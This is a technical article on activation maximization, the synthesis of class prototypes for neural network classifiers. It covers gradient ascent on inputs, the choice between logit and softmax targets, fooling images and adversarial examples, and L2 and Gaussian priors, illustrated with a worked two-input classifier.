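# Activation maximization: synthesising class prototypes with penalties, learned density models and generative decoders

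## What a class prototype is and why one is synthesised

Activation maximization (AM) is a method for studying a trained neural network by searching for an input that makes one chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. The search changes only the input and keeps the network's weights fixed. When the chosen part is the output for a class, such as "ostrich" or the digit 3, researchers call the resulting input a prototype of that class. Most work on AM concerns image classifiers, so the prototype is usually a picture.

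A network's output for a class is a single number computed from a very large number of weights, and people can't see from that number what the class looks like. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls the neurons of the top layer abstract for this reason. People can look at images and read text, however, so the method gives them an input that excites the neuron to inspect instead.

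### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a probability p(ω_c|x) for each class ω_c. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, x is a list of 784 numbers. The classifier has layers of hidden units between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum.

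The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can be of any size or sign. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the outputs are positive and add to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the two lower logits both fall to −3, the probability of the leading class rises to about 0.99, although its logit is still 2.

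That quirk affects the choice of target score s(x), the quantity that the search maximises. A search that maximises the probability can succeed by suppressing the rival classes without adding any features of the class itself. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised logits, and they found that maximising probabilities gave visually weak results. However, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, observe that an image with a high logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" output too, because the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what distinguishes a hartebeest. They favour the logarithm of the softmax probability, which depends on the rival classes' logits as well and, in their experience, also optimises well.

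The target can be a hidden unit or a direction in a layer's activation space, as well as a class. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies AM to concept activation vectors, directions that represent labelled concepts such as "pool table" or "horse". It uses the cosine similarity between the layer's activations and the concept's direction as the target score.

Whatever the target, the search uses the gradient of s(x) with respect to the input. Each entry of this gradient gives the rate at which the score would change if one pixel value increased slightly. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradients used to adjust the weights during training. AM instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in small steps.

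### Interpreting a class and explaining a decision

Montavon and colleagues distinguish interpretation from explanation. They define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, to a domain that people can make sense of. A prototype of the class "boat" is therefore an interpretation. They define an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision about one example, such as a heatmap that colours the pixels of a photograph according to how strongly they support the answer "boat".

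Simonyan and colleagues produced both a heatmap and a class image from the gradient of the class logit. For the heatmap, which they called a saliency map, they computed the gradient once for an existing photograph, without changing it, and kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. For the class image, they started from a blank input and repeatedly updated it using the gradient, so the result does not depend on any particular photograph. Olah and colleagues, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), call these two approaches attribution and feature visualization, respectively, and both sets of terms remain in use.

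A prototype can also be too general. If the examples of a class fall into several distinct groups, no single input represents them all, and an investigator may care about only one region, such as patients at a certain stage of a disease. One remedy is to penalise the distance from a reference input x₀ with a term η||x − x₀||². Montavon and colleagues point out that if η is large, the search ends at x₀ itself and the prototype adds no information. A heatmap is then more useful, because it shows which features of x₀ make it representative of the class.

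### Synthesis and dataset search

A simpler way to find inputs that strongly activate a unit is to run a large collection of images through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and keep the images with the highest activations, often the top nine. This method needs no optimisation, and every result is a real picture.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) considered this approach in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the technical report that introduced the name "activation maximization", and found it inadequate. It leaves open how many images to keep and how to combine them. Also, only part of each image may cause the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by inspection.

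Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) give an example of this ambiguity in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, the photograph alone does not show whether the grass contributes. They argue that if an image synthesised from scratch for the lawn mower output also contains grass, one can be more confident that the network has learned to use that context. This argument is sound only if the grass came from the classifier, and a prior learned from photographs of mowers on lawns could also have supplied it.

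An image-captioning network provides a stronger case. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images that made the network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and obtained branches and trees with no birds in them. When they used Photoshop to erase the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still included a bird. A search for the photographs that best fit the caption would probably have returned birds on branches and hidden the problem. The edited photograph matters as much as the synthetic images because it tests whether the network needs a bird in the image to output a caption about one, without relying on any prior over images.

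Dataset search also needs a dataset that resembles the network's training images, and an outsider may not know what those were. Even a large collection covers very little of the space of possible images, so the most informative picture may not be in it.

The choice of dataset can change what a neuron appears to encode. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this by ranking sentences by how strongly they activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a Wikipedia-based set opened with dates and described events, and those from a collection of novels had characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each list alone suggested a clear meaning for the neuron. Across four datasets, the annotated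 neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Randomly chosen directions in the activation space produced equally convincing lists, so a clear theme among the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron encodes that theme. The experiment used text, but the same ranking procedure can be applied to other kinds of data.

Dataset search avoids some of the weaknesses of synthesis. Real examples can be varied, and an investigator can inspect weak and moderate activations as well as extreme ones, whereas an optimiser generally returns one extreme case, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge in *Feature Visualization*. However, the top nine photographs may also all show only one of several kinds of stimulus that the unit responds to. Real photographs are recognisable, while an unconstrained search usually ends in a fooling image, such as the field of high-frequency noise that Nguyen and colleagues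 show the ImageNet classifier CaffeNet labelling "bell pepper". But the theoretical results in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) imply that someone could build a network whose most activating natural images mislead. Whether people learn more from synthetic images than from photographs must be tested by experiment.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint on the vision model DINOv3, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) still describe a trade-off between retrieval, which is limited by finite data, and optimisation, which is prone to producing images unlike any natural one. They also argue that images that strongly activate a feature are rare, so a rule that accepts every image above a threshold collects mostly images that barely pass it. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and alter what the feature appears to mean.

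*Feature Visualization* places the two approaches at opposite ends of one scale. At one end the search may return any array of pixels, and at the other it may return only members of a dataset, which amounts to a very strong prior. Moving towards the dataset makes the results more realistic but brings back the risk of misleading correlations, such as the grass under the lawn mower. The variants of AM fall between the two ends.

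### Origins

The idea comes from neuroscience, where a cell's preferred stimulus is one that makes it fire strongly. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cat's visual cortex and getting no response to spots of light and dark. After several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel is quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. Their experiments identified cells that respond to edges at particular orientations. Later researchers found human neurons with far more abstract preferences. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to pictures of her in costume and to her written name, so no single picture would have described what it responds to.

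Neuroscientists had also treated the search for effective stimuli as an optimisation problem. The review *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) defines the optimal stimulus as x* = argmax f(x), where f(x) is the firing rate and x ranges over the permitted stimuli. Experimenters cannot differentiate a living cell's firing rate with respect to the stimulus, so an early method called ALOPEX, applied to neurons in the frog's visual system, changed the stimulus at random, correlated the changes with the firing rate, and adjusted the stimulus accordingly. Other groups used genetic algorithms, which generate new stimuli from the most effective ones.

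Two difficulties in that literature also apply to networks. The optimum may be a ridge of equally good stimuli rather than a single peak. Many neurons also fire more whenever the contrast rises, so experimenters often fix the total energy of the stimulus to prevent the search from simply raising the contrast.

Erhan and colleagues imposed the same kind of limit on artificial units by maximising a hidden unit's activation over inputs of a fixed norm ρ (the norm ||x|| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). They had trained their networks without labels on MNIST handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For each unit, they started from nine images of random pixels, followed the exact gradient and rescaled the input after each step to the average norm of the dataset. To their surprise, most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This no longer held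 for 20 × 20 patches, and they doubted that a higher-layer unit would have a simple description on larger images.

Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to larger images, using a convolutional network they had trained on 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Because of the labels, they knew which unit stood for each class, whereas with an unsupervised network an investigator must first find out which unit, if any, does so. Instead of fixing the image's norm, they subtracted a penalty on the squared norm. The resulting images were recognisable, though they often mixed several aspects of a class. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues optimised the input to an image-generating network instead of optimising pixels directly.

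Researchers have since applied activation maximization to neuroscience in turn. Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that two teams used such generators to synthesise stimuli for neurons in living macaques. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a model to predict human brain-scan responses from a network's activations, and optimises images to raise the predicted response of a chosen brain region.

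### Three objectives

Montavon and colleagues write the main variants as three objectives, all with the log-probability of the class as the target score. Each variant searches for the input, or the code, that maximises its objective.

- log p(ω_c|x) − λ||x||². The L2 penalty favours inputs near the origin, and the constant λ sets how much closeness to the origin counts against the class response.
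- log p(ω_c|x) + log p(x). An expert, meaning a density model p(x) learned from data, replaces the penalty and favours inputs that resemble the data.
- log p(ω_c|g(z)) − λ||z||². A decoder g turns a code z into an input, the search changes the code instead of the pixels, and the penalty keeps the code near the centre of the code space.

They compared the three objectives on a small classifier of MNIST digits. The classifier assigned every prototype to its intended class with full certainty, but only the expert and the decoder gave sharp, realistic-looking digits. The classifier's confidence therefore can't be used to distinguish good prototypes from poor ones, and the difference in appearance must come from the priors. In this experiment, the first objective also penalised distance from the average image of the class, and the third penalised distance from its average code, so the search for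 a 3 began with some information about what a 3 looks like.

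## Gradient ascent on the input

The L2 penalty, the expert and the decoder all rely on the same search procedure, gradient ascent. The procedure is simplest without any of them, when the target score s(x) is the only quantity that the search maximises. It has five steps:

1. Choose a starting input x, such as an image of random pixels.
2. Run x through the network and record the target score s(x). This is the forward pass.
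3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient ∇s(x).
4. Update the input with the rule x ← x + η∇s(x), where the step size η is a small positive number.
5. Return to step 2 with the new input, or stop if the score is high enough, has levelled off, or the search has used up its allotted steps.

Backpropagation first computes how the score depends on the activations in the layer just below the target, then on those in the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels.

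A small step along the gradient raises the score because s(x + η∇s(x)) ≈ s(x) + η||∇s(x)||². The added term is positive unless the gradient is zero. The approximation treats the network as linear near x, so it holds only for small steps.

Researchers choose different starting images and stopping rules. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1 and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image because they had subtracted that average from their data. The procedure has changed little since. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to the convolutional kernels of MicrobiaNet, starting from a 128 × 128 colour image of random noise and running until convergence. Zhu and Cangelosi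 (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000 steps for every image, on both convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

### Local maxima, starting points and step size

The score of a deep network can have many separate peaks because its hidden units switch on and off as the input changes. The peak that gradient ascent climbs therefore depends on where it starts. In a convex optimisation problem, the score would be shaped like a single dome, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size would reach the top from any starting point.

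Erhan and colleagues proposed running the search from several random starts. If the runs end in different patterns, an investigator can average them, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. Their runs mostly produced similar patterns and activations, so they concluded that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the units' responses had one dominant peak. They also fed each unit's pattern back into the network, measured the other units' activations, and found that the patterns mostly excited the units they had been made for.

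However, a unit may respond to several kinds of input even when different runs produce similar images. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that random starts often lead to similar images in larger networks too, although some units have several distinct preferences. For example, one face-detecting unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces. Random starting images all lack structure, so they may lead to the same activation peak and leave others unexplored.

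The step size η also affects the result. If it is too small, the search is very slow, and if it is too large, the linear approximation fails and the score can fall. Erhan and colleagues found that one value worked for all the units in a layer. According to the survey, networks of different depths often need different settings, which makes it hard to compare what they have learned. A difference between their prototypes could come from the settings.

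The score is a poor guide for choosing settings. When Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images with a generator, they tried random combinations of step size, number of steps and penalty weight, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its image was. Choosing settings by appearance is reasonable if the aim is a picture people can recognise, but it adds a preference for recognisable images that is not written into the objective.

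### Logits, probabilities and their gradients

For a class output, the target score can be the logit, the softmax probability or the logarithm of that probability. Let a_c be the logit for class c. Its softmax probability is p_c = exp(a_c) / Σ_j exp(a_j), where the sum runs over all classes. Taking logarithms gives

log p_c = a_c − log Σ_j exp(a_j).

The gradient of the last term is Σ_j p_j∇a_j, the average of all the logits' gradients weighted by the classes' probabilities. The gradient of the probability itself follows from the rule ∇log p_c = ∇p_c / p_c. The three targets therefore have these gradients:

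| Target | Gradient with respect to the input |
|---|---|
| Logit | ∇a_c |
| Log-softmax | ∇a_c − Σ_j p_j∇a_j |
| Softmax probability | p_c(∇a_c − Σ_j p_j∇a_j) |

The gradient of the softmax probability p_c is p_c times the gradient of its logarithm, so the two point in the same direction and differ only in length. If a network gives 1,000 classes roughly equal probabilities at the starting input, p_c is about 0.001, and the first step on the probability is about a thousand times shorter than the first step on its logarithm. If the probability later reaches 0.5, the factor has grown 500-fold, so a step size that suits the start of the search may be far too large in the middle.

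This scaling may explain the weak images that Simonyan and colleagues got by maximising probabilities, which they attributed to the suppression of rival classes. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* that the cause may instead have been poor numerical conditioning, since the softmax gradient vanishes as p_c approaches zero. The log-softmax gradient contains the same rival terms, yet it worked well in their experiments, which supports their explanation. A penalty on the input could have added to the difference. When a probability rises from 0.001 to 1, it gains less than 1 while its logarithm gains about 6.9, so the same penalty weighs more heavily against the gain in probability.

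Researchers still disagree about which target to use. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise logits, for the same reason as Simonyan and colleagues. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues recommend the log-softmax, partly because adding log p_c to the log-probability of the image gives the joint log-probability of the image and class, apart from modelling errors. This matters once the objective includes an expert.

### Why a high logit need not isolate a class

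The example of the hartebeest and the impala shows why the choice of target matters. Suppose u measures features the two antelopes share, such as body shape, and v measures features found only in hartebeests. Let the hartebeest logit be 3u + v and the impala logit be 4u, and let the search change u and v directly. The gradient of the hartebeest logit is (3, 1), so one step adds 3η to u and η to v. This raises the hartebeest logit by 10η but the impala logit by 12η, so the search increases its target while the network's answer shifts towards "impala".

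The log-softmax gradient can be rewritten as a sum of comparisons with each rival class:

∇log p_c = Σ_{j≠c} p_j(∇a_c − ∇a_j).

Each comparison is weighted by the rival's current probability. If hartebeest and impala were the only classes, the gradient would be proportional to (3, 1) − (4, 0) = (−1, 1), and the search would add hartebeest features while removing the shared ones. If there are also 998 other classes whose logits do not depend on u or v, and all 1,000 classes start equally probable, the gradient is about (2.99, 1.00). This is almost the same as the hartebeest logit's gradient, because nearly all the weight lies on the 998 unrelated classes. As their probabilities fall, the impala gains weight and the search turns towards the features that separate the two antelopes.

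The log-softmax gradient also shrinks as the probability of the target class approaches 1. At a probability of 0.9999, the weights on all the other classes add up to only 0.0001. The gradient of the logit does not shrink in this way.

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen and colleagues compared prototypes of similar classes, made by maximising logits. Some pairs differed in the same ways as the training photographs. The impala prototypes had longer horns and yellower skin than the hartebeest prototypes, and the bullfrogs had darker, rougher skin than the tree frogs. The prototypes of Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, but so were the photographs that most strongly activated the two outputs. When they maximised softmax probabilities instead, a preliminary test gave distinct patterns for the two elephants. They did not publish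 these images and said that interpreting them needed more work.

Maximising a class's logit is suited to finding whatever raises the evidence for that class, including features that other classes share. Maximising the log-softmax is better suited to finding what raises the class's score relative to other classes. To compare two particular classes, an investigator can also maximise one logit while minimising the other, as the survey suggests for the impala and the hartebeest.

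### Hidden units, channels and features

The update rule works for any quantity that has a gradient with respect to the input, so changing the target changes only where backpropagation begins. In a convolutional network, a small filter scans the whole image and produces an activation at each position. Together, these activations form a channel, and a search can target the whole channel or a single position within it. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. Zhu and Cangelosi treat the values of the same entry in every token as a channel and combine them.

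Other targets combine many units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of a group of neurons that contributed to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) maximises a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, chosen because it is dominant for a particular class. Both add hand-designed priors to the search.

Maximising the sum of several activations can raise some of them without raising the others. When Nguyen and colleagues used their generator to maximise two class outputs at once, the one that was easier to activate often dominated. Optimising for "bell pepper" and "candle" together could produce a picture of a pepper with no candle. They added a penalty on the difference between the two activations to keep them similar.

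Hidden units can also have flat regions where the gradient is zero. A rectified linear unit, the most common kind, outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. If the unit is inactive at the starting image, gradient ascent on its output has no gradient to follow. Erhan and colleagues maximised the weighted sum before the nonlinearity, which avoids the zero gradient at the target unit itself. The same problem can arise with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, since each is inactive for most inputs.

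### A two-input example

A classifier with only two inputs is small enough to solve by hand under every prior. Its inputs are

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Here s is the signal that the classifier should detect, and d is a distractor that contaminates the first input and carries no information about the signal. (In this example, s alone always means the signal, and s(x) means the target score.) The signal and distractor are independent and have mean zero. Their variances are 1 and 4, respectively, so the distractor is typically twice as large.

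The classifier computes a raw score w·x with the weights w = (1, −1). This recovers the signal exactly:

w·x = x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s.

If the classifier used x₁ alone, its score would have variance 5, with four-fifths of it coming from the distractor. The weight of −1 on x₂ removes the distractor's contribution, but does not mean that x₂ contains any of the signal.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, examined this problem in models of brain recordings. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) builds on their work and shows that a linear model's weight vector need not match the signal's direction, because the weights must cancel the distractor. Rotating the distractor's direction rotates the weights even if the signal stays the same. In the two-input example, if x₂ were 2d instead of d, the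 weights that recover the signal would change from (1, −1) to (1, −½).

Researchers who interpret brain scans face the same problem. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example with two measured brain connections, one equal to a behaviour minus noise and the other equal to the noise alone. The best prediction adds them with equal weights, although the second is unrelated to the behaviour. The paper's remedy is to compute the covariance of each input with the prediction. In the two-input classifier, the covariances of x₁ and x₂ with the score are 1 and 0, so the signal lies along (1, 0), while the weights point along (1, −1).

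Now apply gradient ascent to the raw score. The gradient of w·x is w at every point, so each step adds ηw to the input. After t steps,

x = x₀ + tηw, and the score is w·x₀ + 2ηt.

The factor 2 is ||w||², since 1² + (−1)² = 2. Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the search reaches (1, −1) after 10 steps, with a score of 2. After 1,000 steps it reaches (100, −100), with a score of 200, although the scores of real inputs have a standard deviation of 1. The score has no maximum, so it keeps rising as the search continues. A different starting point x₀ shifts the path, but the search still moves in the direction of w, so x₀ has less and less effect on the proportions of the result.

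Half of each increase in the score comes from raising x₁ and half from lowering x₂. But in real inputs with a large signal, x₂ averages zero. Someone who took (100, −100) as a picture of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal makes x₂ strongly negative, though the result does accurately show how the classifier uses its inputs.

Maximising a probability instead of the raw score still leaves the search without a stopping point. If the classifier converts its score with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)), the gradient of log p is (1 − p)w. The steps shrink as p approaches 1, but their direction never changes and p never reaches 1. The search needs a prior to have a stopping point, and each of the three kinds of prior produces a different result for this classifier.

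### Fooling images

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the search can change direction and may reach a peak. The survey's "bell pepper" image, which the search reached from random pixels, shows a typical result without a prior. The image is high-frequency, meaning that neighbouring pixels differ abruptly, and no pepper is visible.

The high frequencies have two compatible explanations. According to the survey, nothing in a pixel-space update makes neighbouring pixels change together. Zhu and Cangelosi add that the gradient itself often has large high-frequency components, whereas natural images consist mostly of gradual changes. *Probing the Probes* also reports high-frequency artefacts with a newer target, similarity to a concept direction, when it is maximised without further constraints.

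Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confident a network could be about such images. They used a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, and started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. They used gradient ascent to raise a class's softmax probability until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding regularisation, as Simonyan and colleagues had done, made them easier to recognise and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

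The same team also produced the effect without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that mutates images at random and keeps those that raise the network's confidence in any class. On a small classifier of MNIST digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images with at least 99.99% confidence for every digit. On ImageNet, mutating pixels independently was much less effective. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more.

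The researchers then evolved small networks that computed each pixel's colour from its position, an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence on ImageNet reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. Both experiments used the same classifier, so the choice of encoding strongly affected the results.

Many of the patterned images contained recognisable fragments of their class. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. When the team erased some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They took this to mean that the network relied more on local features than on an object's overall structure. Their later work with a generator challenged that view, because the prototypes of many classes showed whole, coherent objects. A fooling image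 can therefore reveal a feature that the network uses, but if the image doesn't show a whole object, that is only weak evidence that the network hasn't learned one.

Some of the images also fooled other networks. The team trained two ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture and different random starting weights, and evolved patterned images for each. On average, the two classifiers gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, but both did so with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on the top label for about 20% of the images. The images thus reflected both features that several networks had learned and peculiarities of one network's weights.

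One remedy is to give the classifier an extra class for fooling images and retrain it. On MNIST this failed through 15 rounds of retraining, as evolutionary search kept finding new images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also labelled 64% of a separate set of recognisable patterned images as fooling images, so it had learned to detect the general style of the generated images, which is a narrower defence than recognising when an image belongs to none of the classes.

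### Starting from a photograph

When the search starts from a photograph and moves only a short distance, it can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged to people but receives a different label. In the survey's example, a network labelled a school bus "ostrich" after the image was slightly altered. This search uses the same update rule as one for an "ostrich" prototype and differs mainly in its starting point. It can raise the ostrich score without drawing an ostrich, since the bus is still visible in the altered image.

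Adversarial examples also show why a prototype must do more than look realistic. The altered photograph has natural colours and a coherent object, but it inherited both from the starting image, so they do not show what the network associates with ostriches.

### Why high-dimensional inputs make this easy

The problem arises largely because images have many pixels. Suppose that the score is roughly linear near an image and that a search may change each pixel by at most ε. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score gives the largest total gain, ε Σ_i|g_i|, where g_i is the gradient entry for pixel i. This gain grows with the number of pixels, even if ε stays fixed.

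For example, suppose every gradient entry has size 0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is one grey level, or 1/255. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so the score rises by about 0.03. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, the size that CaffeNet accepts, has 154,587 inputs, so the score rises by about 6. If the score is a logit and the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of the class about 400-fold. Real gradients vary across pixels and between networks, but many small changes still add up.

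Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel. In the larger image, it would typically change the score by about 0.015. So a network can be reliable on noisy photographs, yet a change aligned with its gradient can easily cause errors.

Small changes account for adversarial examples, but fooling images lie far from any photograph and need another explanation. The leading hypothesis of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune is that they result from how a classifier divides the input space. A classifier learns p(ω_c|x), the probability of a class given an image, and divides the entire space among its classes. The training images fill only a tiny part of that space, so the region assigned to a class can be far larger than the part its examples occupy. An input deep inside the region can receive high confidence without resembling any of those examples. Nguyen,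 Yosinski and Clune cite Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who trace such large regions of high confidence to the locally linear behaviour of networks in high-dimensional spaces.

The two-input classifier has the same flaw. It assigns a positive score to every point with x₁ greater than x₂, which is half the plane, and its score is highest far from the data. A plot would reveal the problem in two dimensions, but a space with 154,587 dimensions can't be plotted.

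A model of p(x), the probability of the image itself, could identify a fooling image by assigning it a low probability. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen et al.) describes a search without a prior as one that uses a uniform p(x), under which every array of pixels is equally likely. The gradient of log p(x) is then zero everywhere, so no term in the update pulls the input back towards the data.

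## The L2 penalty and other hand-designed priors

The simplest way to keep the search near ordinary inputs is to subtract a penalty that grows with the input's distance from a fixed point. The L2 penalty measures distance from the origin, so the search maximises s(x) − λ||x||². Researchers choose the form of this penalty in advance rather than training a model to obtain it, and the same is true of the smoothing terms, random transformations and frequency limits that others later added.

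### The penalised update

The gradient of ||x||² is 2x, because the derivative of each squared pixel value x_i² is 2x_i. Gradient ascent on the penalised objective therefore follows the rule

x ← x + η(∇s(x) − 2λx) = (1 − 2ηλ)x + η∇s(x).

Each update multiplies the whole input by 1 − 2ηλ, which is slightly less than 1 for suitable settings, and then adds the usual gradient step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the factor is 0.9. A pixel that no longer affects the score loses a tenth of its value at every update and has about 35% of it left after ten.

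The search comes to rest where the shrinkage cancels the gradient step, which happens when ∇s(x*) = 2λx*. Dividing by 2λ gives

x* = ∇s(x*) / (2λ).

Each pixel's value in the prototype is thus proportional to the score's gradient at that pixel, so a pixel that doesn't affect the score ends at exactly zero.

Simonyan and colleagues added the average training image back to each finished prototype, so a value of zero appears as the average colour at that position, which is close to grey. This explains why L2 prototypes are, as Montavon and colleagues describe them, mostly grey with a few edges and patches of colour at strategic places. The images produce a strong class response but often look unnatural.

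### The penalty as a Gaussian prior

The L2 penalty is also a simple probability model of images. Suppose that each of the n pixel values follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ², independently of the others. The log-density of an image is then

log p(x) = −||x||² / (2σ²) − (n/2) log(2πσ²).

The last term does not depend on x, so it has no effect on the search. If λ = 1/(2σ²), the first term is −λ||x||², so subtracting the penalty is the same as adding this log-density, up to a constant. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a variance of 1, and a λ of 0.1 to a variance of 5.

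If the target is log p(ω_c|x), Bayes' rule turns the whole objective into the log-density of inputs given the class, plus a constant. The prototype would be the most probable member of its class if real images followed this Gaussian, but they do not. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves its density under the Gaussian unchanged, because the model treats pixels as independent. The Gaussian's most probable image is blank, and a random sample from it looks like television static. The penalty therefore limits how extreme the pixel values are, but not how they are arranged.

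A very small λ corresponds to a very wide Gaussian, so the search behaves almost as if it had no prior. A very large λ keeps x close to zero, where the gradient is nearly ∇s(0). The prototype is then approximately ∇s(0)/(2λ), a faint copy of the gradient at the blank image, which shows only how the network responds to slight changes in that image. Useful values lie in between, and researchers usually find them by looking at the results.

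### The two-input classifier with a penalty

The two-input classifier, with weights w = (1, −1), had no prototype without a prior because its raw score w·x can rise without limit. With λ = ½, the search maximises w·x − ½||x||². The gradient is w − x, which is zero only at

x* = w = (1, −1).

Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the search covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. It reaches about (0.65, −0.65) after 10 steps and (0.99, −0.99) after 50.

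The penalty gives the search an end point but does not change its direction. The prototype shows the weights exactly, but it misrepresents the signal because it still contains −1 for x₂, which carries none of the signal. For any other λ the solution is w/(2λ), so λ affects only the prototype's length.

The penalty also doesn't depend on how the two inputs vary together. In real data, x₁ and x₂ usually have the same sign, because both contain the distractor. If the signal and distractor are Gaussian, the input (1, 1) is about seven times as probable as (1, −1), yet both have the same penalty.

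A log-probability target gives the same direction with a different length. The search now maximises log σ(w·x) − λ||x||², where σ is the logistic function. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(1 − σ(w·x))w = 2λx.

The solution must be a multiple of w, so x* = αw, and the multiplier α satisfies

α = (1 − σ(α||w||²)) / (2λ).

This equation has α on both sides and needs a numerical solution. For w = (1, −1), the results are as follows:

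| λ | Prototype for the raw score | Prototype for the log-probability | Probability p at the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, −1) | (0.34, −0.34) | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | (5, −5) | (0.82, −0.82) | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | (50, −50) | (1.68, −1.68) | 0.97 |

The choice of λ matters more when the target is a logit than when it is a log-probability. Cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the logit prototype 50 times as long but the log-probability prototype only five times as long, because the gradient of the log-probability shrinks as p approaches 1.

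Multiplying both weights by √2 gives ||w||² = 4. With λ = 0.1, the solution is then α ≈ 0.53 and p ≈ 0.89, and the prototype is about (0.75, −0.75). It is fainter than the original classifier's prototype of (0.82, −0.82), although the new classifier assigns it a higher probability. A steeper classifier reaches a given probability with a smaller input, so a faint prototype does not imply a weak response.

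### Centring the penalty on a class mean

Montavon and colleagues used the penalty λ||x − x̄||² in their experiment on MNIST digits, where x̄ is the mean of the class. This corresponds to a Gaussian centred on x̄, and each step now pulls the input towards the class mean. For the raw score of the two-input classifier, the solution becomes

x* = x̄ + w/(2λ).

Suppose the signal is Gaussian and the class consists of all inputs with a positive signal. The signal then averages about 0.80 within the class and the distractor averages zero, so x̄ ≈ (0.80, 0). With λ = ½, the prototype is (1.80, −1). With λ = 5, it is (0.90, −0.10), which is close to the true direction of the signal, (1, 0).

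Almost all of that improvement comes from the mean, which does not depend on the classifier. A much worse classifier with weights (1, 0), which does not cancel the distractor, would give (0.90, 0) under the same penalty. A strong pull towards the class mean makes prototypes more typical of the data but hides differences between classifiers. The same caution applies to the MNIST prototypes.

### Smoothness, transformations and patches

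Other priors constrain the arrangement of the pixels. A researcher can replace λ||x||² with any penalty R(x) and follow its gradient, or can apply an operation r to the image at each step:

x ← r(x) + η∇s(x).

The L2 penalty is the case in which r multiplies the image by 1 − 2ηλ. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that the form with r is more general, because r does not have to be differentiable.

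Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. *SALVE* defines it as

TV(x) = Σ √((x_{c,i+1,j} − x_{c,i,j})² + (x_{c,i,j+1} − x_{c,i,j})²),

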